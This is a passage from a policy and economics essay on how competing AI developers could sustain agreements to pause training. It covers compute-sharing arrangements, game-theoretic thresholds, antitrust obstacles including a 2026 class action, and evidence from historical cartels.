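How small p is depends partly on whether the developer behind can overtake the leader. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, find that even a tiny head start can sometimes keep rivals out of a race, depending on whether they can leapfrog the leader. Frontier developers are close enough for a new training method to reverse their order, so few of them are likely to think they have already lost. A company in second place can also earn a great deal from its models, so stopping is costly even if it never catches up.

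The leader might not use the extra time well either. A short pause may do little to make AI safer, and progress might come too abruptly for a lead to remain secure. But if the conditions hold, the trailing developer doesn't have to prove it is sincere, because the leader can slow down safely as long as it would see the other developer restart in time to respond.

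## Agreements to share compute

A developer that pauses training has to keep paying for chips that a rival may be able to use. Developers could therefore promise to share compute as well as to pause. Sharing is harder to promise than pausing because it means giving something to a competitor. But if the others break their promises, a developer can stop sharing, which is a milder response than resuming training.

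### Four forms of sharing

| Form | What a developer gives | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Lending spare compute | Chips for a limited time | The chips |
| A common pool for safety work | Chips that every member can use | The chips, but not what others learned by using them |
| A joint training project | Chips, staff and methods, for a model that all members own | The chips and staff, but not the methods |
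| Stopping to assist a rival | Whatever the leading developer needs | Very little, because it has given up its place in the race |

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) recommends pooling compute for safety work, partly so that smaller developers can take part and partly so that safety tests still get compute when it is scarce. Felstead also suggests building models jointly, but only to evaluate safety, and leaves the structure of any formal agreement to later work.

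### Lending as insurance without a court

Economists have studied similar promises among villagers who help each other through bad harvests. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without Commitment*, ask how much two households can insure each other when no court will enforce the arrangement. Each household helps today only because it would lose future help if it refused.

Suppose that in each period one of two developers, chosen at random, needs extra compute. A loan is worth 9 to the borrower and costs the lender 3. If the lender refuses, neither lends again. Each developer expects to borrow half the time and lend half the time, so the arrangement is worth an average of ½ × 9 − ½ × 3 = 3 per period to each. The lender therefore gives up 3 now to keep an average of 3 in every later period, which is worth 3δ/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor. This is at least 3, and the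 arrangement holds, if δ ≥ 0.5.

This assumes that the borrower doesn't use the loan to overtake the lender. If the loan also costs the lender 4 in competitive position, its total cost is 7 and the arrangement is worth only 1 per period. The lender then agrees only if δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 7, or δ ≥ 0.875. In general, if a loan is worth v to the borrower and costs the lender k, the condition is δ ≥ 2k/(v + k).

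Smaller loans are easier to sustain if the first chips are the most useful. If half the loan gives the borrower 6 of the 9 in benefit and the lender loses 3.5, the threshold falls from 0.875 to about 0.74. Coate and Ravallion similarly find that households may be able to insure only part of their losses. In *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, Kocherlakota (1996) shows that the best arrangements also depend on history. A party that is tempted to leave when asked for help gets better terms from then on, until the other party is tempted to leave.

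Insurance also requires that the two sides rarely need help at the same time. Villagers struggle to help each other when a drought ruins everyone's harvest, and AI developers may have a similar problem when demand for AI rises everywhere at once. If both developers are short of compute in half of all periods, and neither can lend then, the two thresholds rise to 0.67 and 0.93. A joint pause would ease the shortage by freeing chips from training.

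### When only the borrower knows its need

A developer can almost always find some use for free compute. Suppose the developer chosen to borrow is short of compute only half the time. A loan is worth 9 to it when it is short and 1 when it isn't, and the lender can't tell which is the case. If every request succeeds, each developer asks whenever it can, and the average loan is worth 5 to the borrower. If the lender loses 3 on each loan, half the loans take more from the lender than they give the borrower, but the developers still do better than with no lending. If the lender loses 7, lending on request makes both worse off, and the developers won't sustain it however patient they are.

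The developers could ration loans with tokens. A borrower gives the lender one token, and a developer with no tokens can't borrow until it has lent. The table shows the results for loans that cost 3, at δ = 0.9.

| Arrangement | Share of true shortages met | Average joint gain per period |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders can see who is short | 100% | 3.0 |
| Every request succeeds | 100% | 2.0 |
| One token between the developers | 50% | 1.5 |
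| Three tokens | 75% | 2.3 |
| Six tokens | 86% | 2.6 |

With one token, borrowers are honest, but they are so often unable to borrow that the developers would be better off tolerating false claims. Six tokens work best. With seven, a developer holding several would sometimes use one for a loan it hardly needs. Like the favours and exemptions discussed earlier, the tokens lose their value if the agreement is about to end.

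A price would also discourage false claims, as charges did when developers were dividing up restraint. Any price above 1 stops developers from borrowing when they aren't short. A price between 3 and 9 also covers the lender's cost, so the lender would lend even to a developer it never expected to meet again. If the loan harms the lender's competitive position, the price has to be between 7 and 9. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem suggests that the two sides may fail to agree on a price in such a narrow range when the lender's cost and the borrower's benefit are private.

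### Why a lease is not a sharing agreement

Some AI developers already supply compute to rivals. In October 2025, Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its AI chips, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). Google develops competing models but had also invested about $3 billion in Anthropic. OpenAI also began using Google's cloud in 2025.

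The commitments have since grown. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Anthropic must spend at least $111.1 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. If it uses less than it promised, it pays the difference. It can cancel a further $31.4 billion commitment to Microsoft only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach.

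Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, the parent of Musk's AI company, are easier to leave. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. In June 2026, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month, and either side could give 90 days' notice to leave after the first three months. By October, the payments were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month, and neither side could give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how SpaceX also rents capacity to Google.

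A supplier that leases out compute earns its return immediately and can sue if the customer doesn't pay, so it doesn't have to rely on a promise of future help. None of the reported terms ties the compute to safety work or requires either company to slow down. A commitment to pay for the compute whether or not it is used makes pausing harder.

Leases are also poor insurance if the supplier can reclaim its chips. NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026) reports that Musk said in May 2026 SpaceX would give Anthropic a reasonable way out but might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce. Anthropic would then lose the chips when they were hardest to replace. The longer contracts avoid some of this risk, but CNA reports that Anthropic still warns investors about suppliers that also invest in it and compete with it.

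### Making loans depend on the pause

A lease or loan could support a pause if it ended as soon as the borrower restarted training, because a developer that broke the pause would lose both the pause and the loans. To see how much this helps, we add the loans that cost 3 to the running example, again assuming that the developers know each other's pause costs and see any breach immediately.

A developer is most tempted when it is its turn to lend. By refusing and restarting training together, it saves 3 and gains 2 + c. From the next period on, it loses the 6 − c that the pause was worth to it and the 3 that lending was worth. It keeps both promises if

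δ(9 − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + c,

which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 + c)/14. At δ = 0.9, this holds for pause costs up to 7.6, compared with 5.2 for the pause alone. Developers with costs between 6 and 7.6 would rather race than pause, but they accept the pause to keep access to the loans.

If each loan also weakens the lender's competitive position by 4, the limit is only 5.4, so lending adds almost nothing. The benefit therefore depends on what borrowers do with the chips. A pause helps because a borrower that keeps to it can't use the chips to train a stronger model. The borrower could still use them to win customers from the lender, so the agreement might have to restrict that too.

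The threat to end the loans must also be believable. A supplier that depended on the rent would hesitate to cut off a customer for breaking a pause. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX told US regulators in June 2026 that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models. If so, SpaceX would lose little by cutting Anthropic off. But 90 days' notice is a slow response to a secret restart. A supplier that competes with its customer could also invent a breach to get its chips back, so an independent inspector would have to decide whether the customer had broken the pause.

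### A common pool for safety work

Checking how members use a shared pool of compute is easier than checking whether they are keeping a pause. The operator of a shared data centre can record how many chips each member uses and for how long, without inspecting the members' own buildings. If a member breaks the rules, the operator can shut it out within hours.

But the operator can't take back what a departing company's researchers have learned. While working on the shared system, they may have seen how a rival organises its experiments or which problems it thinks are worth studying. Running every job in isolation would reduce what they see, but it would also reduce what members learn from each other about safety, which is one reason to share compute.

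A pool can also support capability research indirectly. A developer that planned to run safety tests on 1,000 of its own chips can run the tests on the pool's chips instead and use its own for training. The pool's records would show only safety work, even though its only effect was to free up the developer's chips for training. To prevent this, members would have to maintain their previous spending on safety, and an auditor would have to check their accounts.

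Members also choose which chips to send. Suppose each must contribute one rack, and all share the benefits equally. A new rack costs its owner 3 and produces benefits of 9, while an old one costs 1 and produces 2. With three members, each gets back 3 from its own new rack or about 0.7 from an old one, so sending the new one is slightly better for the owner. With five, the owner gets back only 1.8 or 0.4 and does better to send the old rack, even though the group's net benefit is 6 from a new rack and 1 from an old one.

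Developers might find it easiest to give up machines like the Colossus 1 data centre, which SpaceX leased to Anthropic. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (Tom's Hardware) gives the site's mixture of chips as a likely reason for the lease. The lease may still have suited Anthropic, which wanted the site for serving customers and could negotiate a price that reflected its condition. A pool that counted every chip equally would have given SpaceX full credit for more than 220,000 chips, however poorly they worked together on a large job. Members should therefore earn credit for the work their chips complete.

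### Joint research and SEMATECH

Whether a joint project leads to more research or less depends largely on how much rivals learn from each other anyway. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) analyses this with a model in which two companies first choose how much research to do and then compete for customers. If company i does research x and its rival does research y, company i's cost per unit is A − x − βy. The spillover β is the share of the rival's research that also lowers company i's cost.

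A company that decides alone how much research to do ignores the benefit to its rival. It also does less research because lowering its rival's costs makes the rival a stronger competitor. Companies that decide together count both effects. They do more research than they would separately if β is above ½, and less if it is below. The table gives the research per company in an example where the highest price anyone would pay is 10 above the initial cost, each extra unit sold lowers the price by 1, and an amount x of research costs x².

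| Spillover β | Companies choose separately | Companies choose together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

Developers publish much of their safety research, so its spillover is probably high and joint funding should increase it. They guard their training methods closely, so joint control over spending on them could slow progress, as a pacing agreement is meant to do. But members of a joint training project would usually share results as well as a budget. If sharing results raises the spillover, β, from 0.2 to 1, each company's research rises from 2.6 to 4 and its cost falls by 8 instead of about 3. A joint training project could therefore speed up AI development even though it ends the race between its members.

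Sharing compute would also change what a member gains by leaving. Members that all own the newest AI model have less reason to race each other, but any of them can leave with it and start a private training run from it. The economic model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin doesn't cover this, because it assumes that companies carry out the research they agreed on.

SEMATECH, the best-known research consortium in the computer chip industry, avoided some of these difficulties by narrowing its aims. Fourteen American semiconductor companies founded it in 1987, when Japanese companies were taking their markets. The members together contributed about $100 million a year, and the federal government contributed about the same amount. A 1984 law had reduced the legal risk of joint research. The consortium first planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but members were reluctant to reveal their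 own, so it turned to improving the equipment they all bought from the same suppliers. Three members had left by 1993, and federal funding ended in 1996.

In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) compare SEMATECH members with other American semiconductor companies and estimate that SEMATECH led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million. They interpret this as evidence that members shared work they would otherwise have duplicated. That is a good result for an industry trying to save money, but a pool of compute for safety research with the same effect might not increase safety research at all. It would depend on whether the savings came from duplicated tests and whether members spent the money on training.

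The government also paid half of SEMATECH's costs, and the members had a common foreign competitor. A voluntary pool would lack both advantages. SEMATECH's move towards shared equipment suggests that developers might find it easier to build testing tools together than to run a joint training project.

### A matchmaker that taxes cooperation

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary broker that would help developers share compute, data and methods. Kapelko accepts that this would speed up AI, so the broker would charge a Pigouvian fee, equal to the harm a deal does to everyone else. The fees would fund alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as intended. As that research made deployment safer, Tan's "suicide region", in which rivals deploy AI at an expected loss, would shrink and eventually disappear.

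Developers would use the broker if its fee was lower than both the gain from the deal and the cost of arranging the deal themselves. They might still use it once to meet a partner and avoid the fee afterwards. Kapelko proposes excluding anyone caught doing this. Suppose each deal gains a developer 10, its half of the fee is 2, and it expects one deal per period. By avoiding the fee, it saves 2 once but loses 8 in every later period, so the threat of exclusion deters it if δ is above 0.2. But this assumes that an excluded developer finds no more partners, though it has just shown it can deal with one directly.

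Kapelko's expectation that the gains from cooperation will far exceed any reasonable fee is doubtful, because the fee has to rise with the damage from a catastrophe. Suppose two developers are each worth 100, their value grows at a rate of 50% a year, and a deal adds 10 to each. If safety research progresses at a rate of 0.1 a year and has five years to work, Kapelko's formula puts the fee at about 2.4% of the damage. The fee then exceeds the developers' joint gain of 20 if a catastrophe would cost more than about eight times the value of one developer, and a global catastrophe would cost far more. The correct fee would therefore prevent the deal, which may be the right outcome but would leave no money for research.

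Anthropic and SpaceX agreed on their compute leases without such a broker, so the assumption that direct deals are rare and too expensive to arrange is wrong for compute. The assumption may be right for data and methods, because they are harder to value without revealing them. Kapelko's source for the size of the costs of arranging deals is Felstead's paper, a legal analysis of competition policy.

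The fund also has to make AI safer before the leading developer is ready to deploy. Kapelko shows that if too much of the funded research also improves capabilities, no number of deals is enough, because each deal speeds up the race more than it helps safety. The broker would therefore fund only projects with a low measured effect on capabilities, though Kapelko acknowledges that there is no agreed test for some important kinds of safety research.

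Even that understates the problem, because when Kapelko compares the fund with the leading developer, he counts the acceleration from misdirected research but not the acceleration from the deals themselves. In the example above, five deals a year would nearly double the rate at which the developers' value grows. More deals could then fail to help even if every fee went to research with no effect on capabilities. The proposal is more promising for sharing that does little to speed up training, such as joint safety tests, but such sharing would produce less profit to tax.

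### Stopping to assist a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the most far-reaching promise to share. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any other safety-conscious project with good values that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

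The promise's current status is unclear. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But in *Our principles*, published that April, OpenAI's chief executive neither mentions the promise nor withdraws it (Altman, 2026). He writes only that the company expects to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards while praising competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

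The promise would have been hard to rely on even if OpenAI had repeated it. OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival had good values and how close it was to building AGI, and it could always find a reason to doubt the rival's values. The charter also doesn't specify how much compute OpenAI would hand over.

The suggested trigger also comes too early for a company that wants to win. A rival with a 51% chance of success within two years still has a 49% chance of failing in that time, and OpenAI might have a good chance of its own. As the earlier example of a trailing developer showed, stopping is worthwhile for such a company only if its own chance of winning is small. A company that cared mainly about safety might stop sooner, but its rivals would have to trust that safety was its motive.

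Under a more cautious version of the promise, the assisting developer would lend its compute in stages and only for safety work. If the leader used the help to speed up development, the assisting developer could withhold the rest and still be able to compete, so the leader would have a reason to keep to the agreement.

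## How competition law weakens or supports an agreement

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a joint pause is such an agreement. The law affects developers' incentives even if no one takes them to court. They can't count on a judge to enforce the agreement, and telling each other their costs is a legal risk. The first member to confess may escape punishment, and customers can sue the rest.

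### Pausing alone and pausing by agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on such agreements, forbids any "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, so a company acting alone cannot break it. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) therefore sees little risk in Alaga and Schuett's voluntary version of coordinated pausing, where each developer decides for itself, but a high risk in a signed pausing agreement. The commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that help an agreement hold would also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove that the agreement exists.

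A trigger strategy falls somewhere between the two. Each developer pauses as long as its rival does, and in principle they never have to talk. Felstead notes in the earlier paper on collaboration that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination, in which rivals only watch and respond to each other, as a violation. Two developers could therefore lawfully keep up a pause that neither had promised. Starting a pause is harder because racing is also an equilibrium. Each developer needs a reason to expect the other to stop, and the obvious way to provide one is to announce that it will pause.

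Public announcements can be evidence of an agreement. In September 2026, a federal judge in Illinois allowed a price-fixing case against twelve makers of cardboard packaging to go ahead. According to A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026), the judge thought that repeated, closely timed price rises, preceded by public announcements, suggested an agreement. The ruling established only that the claim was plausible, but several developers that announced a pause and stopped training in the same week would have trouble showing that each had decided alone.

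### Safety as a defence

Once a court finds an agreement, it applies one of two tests. Under the per se rule, the agreement is illegal whatever the reasons for it. Under the rule of reason, the court weighs the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Agreements to restrict output normally fall under the per se rule. Holland & Knight considers the choice of test decisive for pacing agreements, and warns that a promise to slow down together would look much worse to a court than joint safety research by companies that set their own timetables.

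US courts may not count safety as a benefit even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. European regulators have also fined carmakers that agreed to hold back cleaner emissions technology.

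AI developers could argue that the per se rule shouldn't apply to them. Courts sometimes avoid it when they have little experience of an arrangement, or when a product can't exist without some limits on competition, as with a sports league. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by safety tests, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to tell it to expect years of litigation.

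A restriction can also survive if it is ancillary, meaning it helps a lawful joint project work. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), two retailers shared a building and agreed not to sell each other's main products. The appeals court applied the rule of reason because the restriction supported the shared project. Developers that pooled compute for safety work could probably defend a ban on using the pool to train commercial models. A promise to stop training on their own chips would be much harder to defend, because the pool could operate without it. This is a problem for the loans discussed earlier, which support a pause only if they end when the borrower restarts training anywhere.

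The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 extended the 1984 law that had helped SEMATECH. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research, and companies that notify the government of their project can limit any damages to the harm actually done. Holland & Knight calls this protection only partial. The act's definition of a joint venture generally excludes exchanges of cost information that the project doesn't need and agreements that restrict members' other research. A joint safety laboratory could qualify, but an agreement to pause training probably could not.

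### A promise that no court will enforce

A court will not order a company to keep an agreement that antitrust law forbids, or to pay damages for breaking it. If the law forbade Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement, its contractual penalties would therefore be unenforceable. The trigger strategy in the running example wouldn't be affected, because its only punishment is a return to racing, which doesn't require a court.

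Deposits become less reliable if competition law could void the agreement. Earlier, a deposit of 8 was enough to deter every developer from signing and then cheating. But a developer that lost its deposit might sue to get it back on the ground that the agreement was void. If it had a 50% chance of winning, the deposit would have to be 16 to deter cheating equally well. A court might instead refuse to help either side, in which case whoever held the money would keep it.

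Compute leases should be easier to enforce than a pause. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), a buyer refused to pay for onions because the sale was part of an illegal scheme to keep onions off the market and support their price. The Supreme Court made the buyer pay because the sale itself was lawful. By the same reasoning, a developer could probably collect rent for its chips even if the lease accompanied an unlawful pause, but it could not use the courts to stop the tenant from training.

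### What a lawsuit adds to the cost of pausing

Customers who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses. Suppose a joint pause costs each developer's customers 2 per period, and those customers have a one-in-three chance of winning. Each developer's expected damages are then ⅓ × 3 × 2 = 2 per period. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government decides not to.

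A developer that secretly keeps training owes damages too, because the agreement itself is the offence. If each period under the agreement adds an expected liability of ℓ, the condition for keeping the pause in the running example becomes

δ ≥ (2 + c)/(8 − ℓ).

The table shows the effect at δ = 0.9 when developers know each other's pause costs.

| Damages | Expected liability per period | Highest pause cost at which the pause holds | Pairs that pause |
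|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.2 | 42% |
| Actual harm only | 0.67 | 4.6 | 33% |
| Three times the harm | 2 | 3.4 | 18% |

Limiting damages to actual harm, as the 1993 act does for joint research, would therefore restore more than half of the lost agreements. The effect on a small developer could be larger than these figures, because American law lets plaintiffs collect the whole group's damages from any one member.

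If signing alone makes a developer liable, breaking the pause doesn't remove the liability. The liability therefore adds no reason to cheat, but it discourages developers from joining. At δ = 0.9, a developer with a pause cost of 2 gains 40 more from a lasting pause than from a race, and a developer with a pause cost of 4 gains 20 more. A one-off liability of 30 would therefore deter only the developer with the higher pause cost from signing.

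### Rewards for the first to confess

The US Justice Department lets the first cartel member to confess escape criminal prosecution. In August 1993 it made this leniency automatic for a company that qualifies before any investigation begins, and extended it to employees who cooperate.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, estimates that the new leniency programme cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59% and raised the rate at which the government detected them by 62%. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so Miller builds a model in which industries move in and out of collusion and the government discovers some of the active cartels. If leniency makes cartels easier to find, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because fewer cartels are left to find. Federal cartel cases over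 a 20-year span follow this pattern, though other changes in enforcement during the 1990s might explain part of it.

Leniency could make a pause fragile in the same way. Suppose the pause in the running example is a crime with a penalty of 40, and the government has a 25% chance of discovering it if nobody confesses. The first developer to confess pays nothing but has to leave the agreement. If both confess at the same time, each has an even chance of being first. Confessing saves a developer an expected penalty of 10, so at δ = 0.9 the pause holds only up to a pause cost of 4.2, down from 5.2.

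Fear of a rival does more damage, because a developer that waits while its rival confesses will certainly pay the full 40. The table shows how likely the rival must be to break the pause in the current period before a developer does better by breaking it first.

| Pause cost c | Without leniency | With leniency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 66% |
| 2 | 89% | 48% |
| 4 | 67% | 7% |

A pause that developers announce is in less danger than these numbers imply. Prosecutors don't need a confession to discover an announced agreement, and they may well not treat a public safety measure as a crime. Leniency is more of a threat to secret side deals, such as an unannounced exchange of training plans. Developers could remove most of the reward for confessing by publishing the whole agreement, but this would make it easier for their customers to sue.

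### The class action of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They claim that the companies reached an illegal agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his call for a slowdown (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. The plaintiffs say subscribers would get less for their money as a result. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

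The plaintiffs' argument closely follows the engineers' case. The complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, denies that competitors may "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. Executives who endorse the same essay haven't necessarily promised each other anything, and none of the statements the complaint reportedly relies on sets a common limit or date. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, but this is stronger evidence of a motive to agree than of an agreement.

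Harm may be just as difficult to prove. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate case in which consumers claimed that Google's agreements with other companies had held back innovation in search. The judge dismissed the claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers would similarly have to show what models they would have had without the alleged agreement. Only the developers know much about how fast they could have progressed. Because that information is private, rivals find it hard to check pacing, and plaintiffs could find it hard to prove harm in court.

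None of the four companies had responded to the suit when Huamani reported it. SpaceXAI later tried to separate itself from the case and take its dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let it separate. That decision doesn't settle whether the companies made an agreement.

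Even if the suit fails, it has made discussing a pause in public costly, so statements of willingness to pause are no longer quite cheap talk. But because sincere and insincere speakers face similar legal bills, the suit may make such statements rarer without making them much more informative.

Developers also face a suit from the opposite direction. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that nonprofit groups sued the same four companies and Meta in a California state court on 12 November, seeking to freeze the development of advanced AI. If the groups won, the companies would have to stop under a court order and would not need an agreement with each other. A law requiring a pause would also make an agreement unnecessary.

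### Whether developers need a waiver

Amodei wants the government to mediate talks between developers or at least allow them. He argues that some of the coordination that would do most to slow development is legally difficult, and Huamani reports that he suggested the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that developers didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start reassuring the public. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also said that Anthropic, OpenAI and a third company could work together on safety without a waiver, according to Business Today.

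The two companies may be thinking of different kinds of cooperation. Felstead expects that most joint safety work, such as testing each other's models or sharing incident reports, would be lawful under the rule of reason, so OpenAI is probably right that this work doesn't need a waiver. But Amodei has also suggested limits on training compute and on using AI to improve AI. These are much closer to restrictions on output, so he has good reason to want legal protection for them.

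Opponents see such agreements as potential cartels. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies, because they could collude and stifle competition. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that some competition lawyers also fear the slowdown is an illegal agreement. The objection has force because developers that could inspect each other's data centres, compare costs and punish breaches to enforce a pause would also be well placed to keep prices high. Felstead accepts this and wants any protection to be narrow, with conditions that prevent its use as a cover for ordinary collusion.

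A waiver from federal agencies could rule out federal prosecution, and with it the reward for confessing, but it wouldn't stop customers or states from suing. In the running example, the expected liability of 2 per period would hardly change. Clearer guidance wouldn't stop these suits either, and only Congress could remove the private ones altogether. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which Felstead would like to cover AI safety.

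While the law remains unclear, a developer that doesn't want to pause can use legal risk as an excuse, so its rivals learn less from its refusal about what a pause would cost it. OpenAI has insisted that no waiver is necessary, which makes that excuse harder for it to use, at least for safety work.

### What an auditor could do with cost data

In the running example, developers that knew each other's costs could sustain more pauses. But the information they would need, such as release dates and product plans, is also what companies need to collude. Felstead warns that exchanging such information can create legal risk even without a formal agreement.

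Sending the data through an independent auditor might not solve the problem. Legal 500 compares two cases in which casino hotels allegedly gave a software company private information and received recommended room prices. In August 2025, one federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over Las Vegas hotels. In July 2026, another revived a suit over Atlantic City hotels, partly because each hotel allegedly knew that its competitors were also supplying data and mostly followed the recommendations. In September 2026, the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would bar a property manager from using software that uses other landlords' sensitive data to set rents. An auditor that turned developers' private costs into training limits would do something similar, and developers would have to obey the limits, whereas the hotels could ignore the recommendations.

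An auditor's risk probably depends on what it does with the data. The ratings below are predictions based on these cases, not settled law.

| What the auditor does | Likely legal risk | Use to a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms whether each developer has kept its own public promise | Low | Exposes a secret restart |
| Publishes safety test results and lets each developer decide how to respond | Fairly low | Gives all developers the same reason to stop |
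| Publishes old or averaged costs | Moderate | Small, because the figures say little about any one rival |
| Announces whether every developer's cost is low enough for a joint pause | High | Removes the fear of pausing alone |
| Uses private costs to set each developer's limit | Very high | Allows those with the lowest costs to hold back most |

Averages are less useful in a small industry. Until 2023, American agencies normally did not challenge a cost survey if a third party ran it, the data were at least three months old, at least five companies contributed and none accounted for more than a quarter of any figure. A survey of only the four defendants in the subscribers' suit would not have met these conditions.

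Publishing only the final limits might not keep the costs secret either. In the earlier example with two training runs, each developer claims a cost of 1 or 5, the one with the lower claim holds back, and a coin toss settles ties. A developer that claims 1 and is still allowed to proceed can work out that its rival also claimed 1, and one that claims 5 and has to hold back can work out that its rival also claimed 5. If both are honest, each developer learns the other's cost for certain a quarter of the time.

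An auditor could reduce the antitrust risk by applying a fixed safety standard and not considering costs. In the mutual-auditor version of coordinated pausing, each developer signs a separate contract with the auditor, and all of them pause if one company's model fails a test. Felstead thinks this could still be a joint restriction on output, but that an independent auditor using objective tests would strengthen the case for judging it under the rule of reason. Felstead also suggests the auditor might be treated as a standards body, since the 1993 act, as amended in 2004, covers standards development. That protection might not extend to a requirement that all developers stop training.

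For now, an auditor faces the least legal risk when it checks promises developers made separately. Holland & Knight note that a company can admit outside evaluators without coordinating with its competitors, and Anthropic has committed to doing so on its own. Such an auditor could confirm that a developer had stopped training, but it couldn't use the developers' costs to decide how much each should hold back. To do that with little legal risk, it would probably have to work for a regulator with the power to make the limits binding.

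## What commercial cartels show

More than a century of evidence from cartels, which are now mostly illegal, shows how long rivals keep promises that courts generally won't enforce. Cartel members, like AI developers who agree to pause training, have private costs and a reason to cheat.

### How long cartels last and what ends them

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews studies of cartels from the nineteenth century to the 1990s. The cartels lasted 3.7 to 10 years on average, depending on the sample. Many collapsed within a year, while others survived for decades.

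The international cartels of 1920 to 1939 may be the closest parallel to a voluntary pause, because members generally thought their contracts were legal but unenforceable in court. The 28 that ended before the Second World War lasted 3.7 years on average. Including those still running when the war began raises the average to 8.3 years.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examines 81 more recent international cartels that American or European authorities had caught and penalised since 1990. Half lasted seven years or more. Almost 80% ended when the authorities intervened, and about one in six had already collapsed because of cheating or outside competition. The 81 cartels operated for a combined 654 years, so such collapses occurred at a rate of only about 2% a year.

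That rate is probably too low for cartels in general, because authorities rarely notice cartels that collapse within months. These early failures are the most relevant to a pause meant to last six weeks or six months. The most durable cartels may also have escaped detection, which would bias the rate in the other direction.

It is also hard to tell whether a cartel ended for legal or economic reasons. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc confessed to a cartel in the feed additive methionine when the cartel no longer had much effect on prices. It didn't mention its cartel in another chemical, methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole market. Some of the cartels that ended with a confession had therefore already lost most of their value for the member that confessed.

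The older samples show more clearly why cartels end without legal action. The table uses figures that Levenstein and Suslow collected. Some cartels in the middle column failed for more than one reason.

| Cause | 50 cartels from case studies | 54 international cartels, 1888–1984 | 71 international cartels, 1920–1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New competitors or substitutes | Just over a third | 33% | 15.5% |
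| Disagreement or cheating | About 30%, mostly disagreement | 33% | 24% |
| War and other outside shocks | 15% | 50%, including legal action | 42% |
| Legal action | Just over 10% | Included above | 18% |

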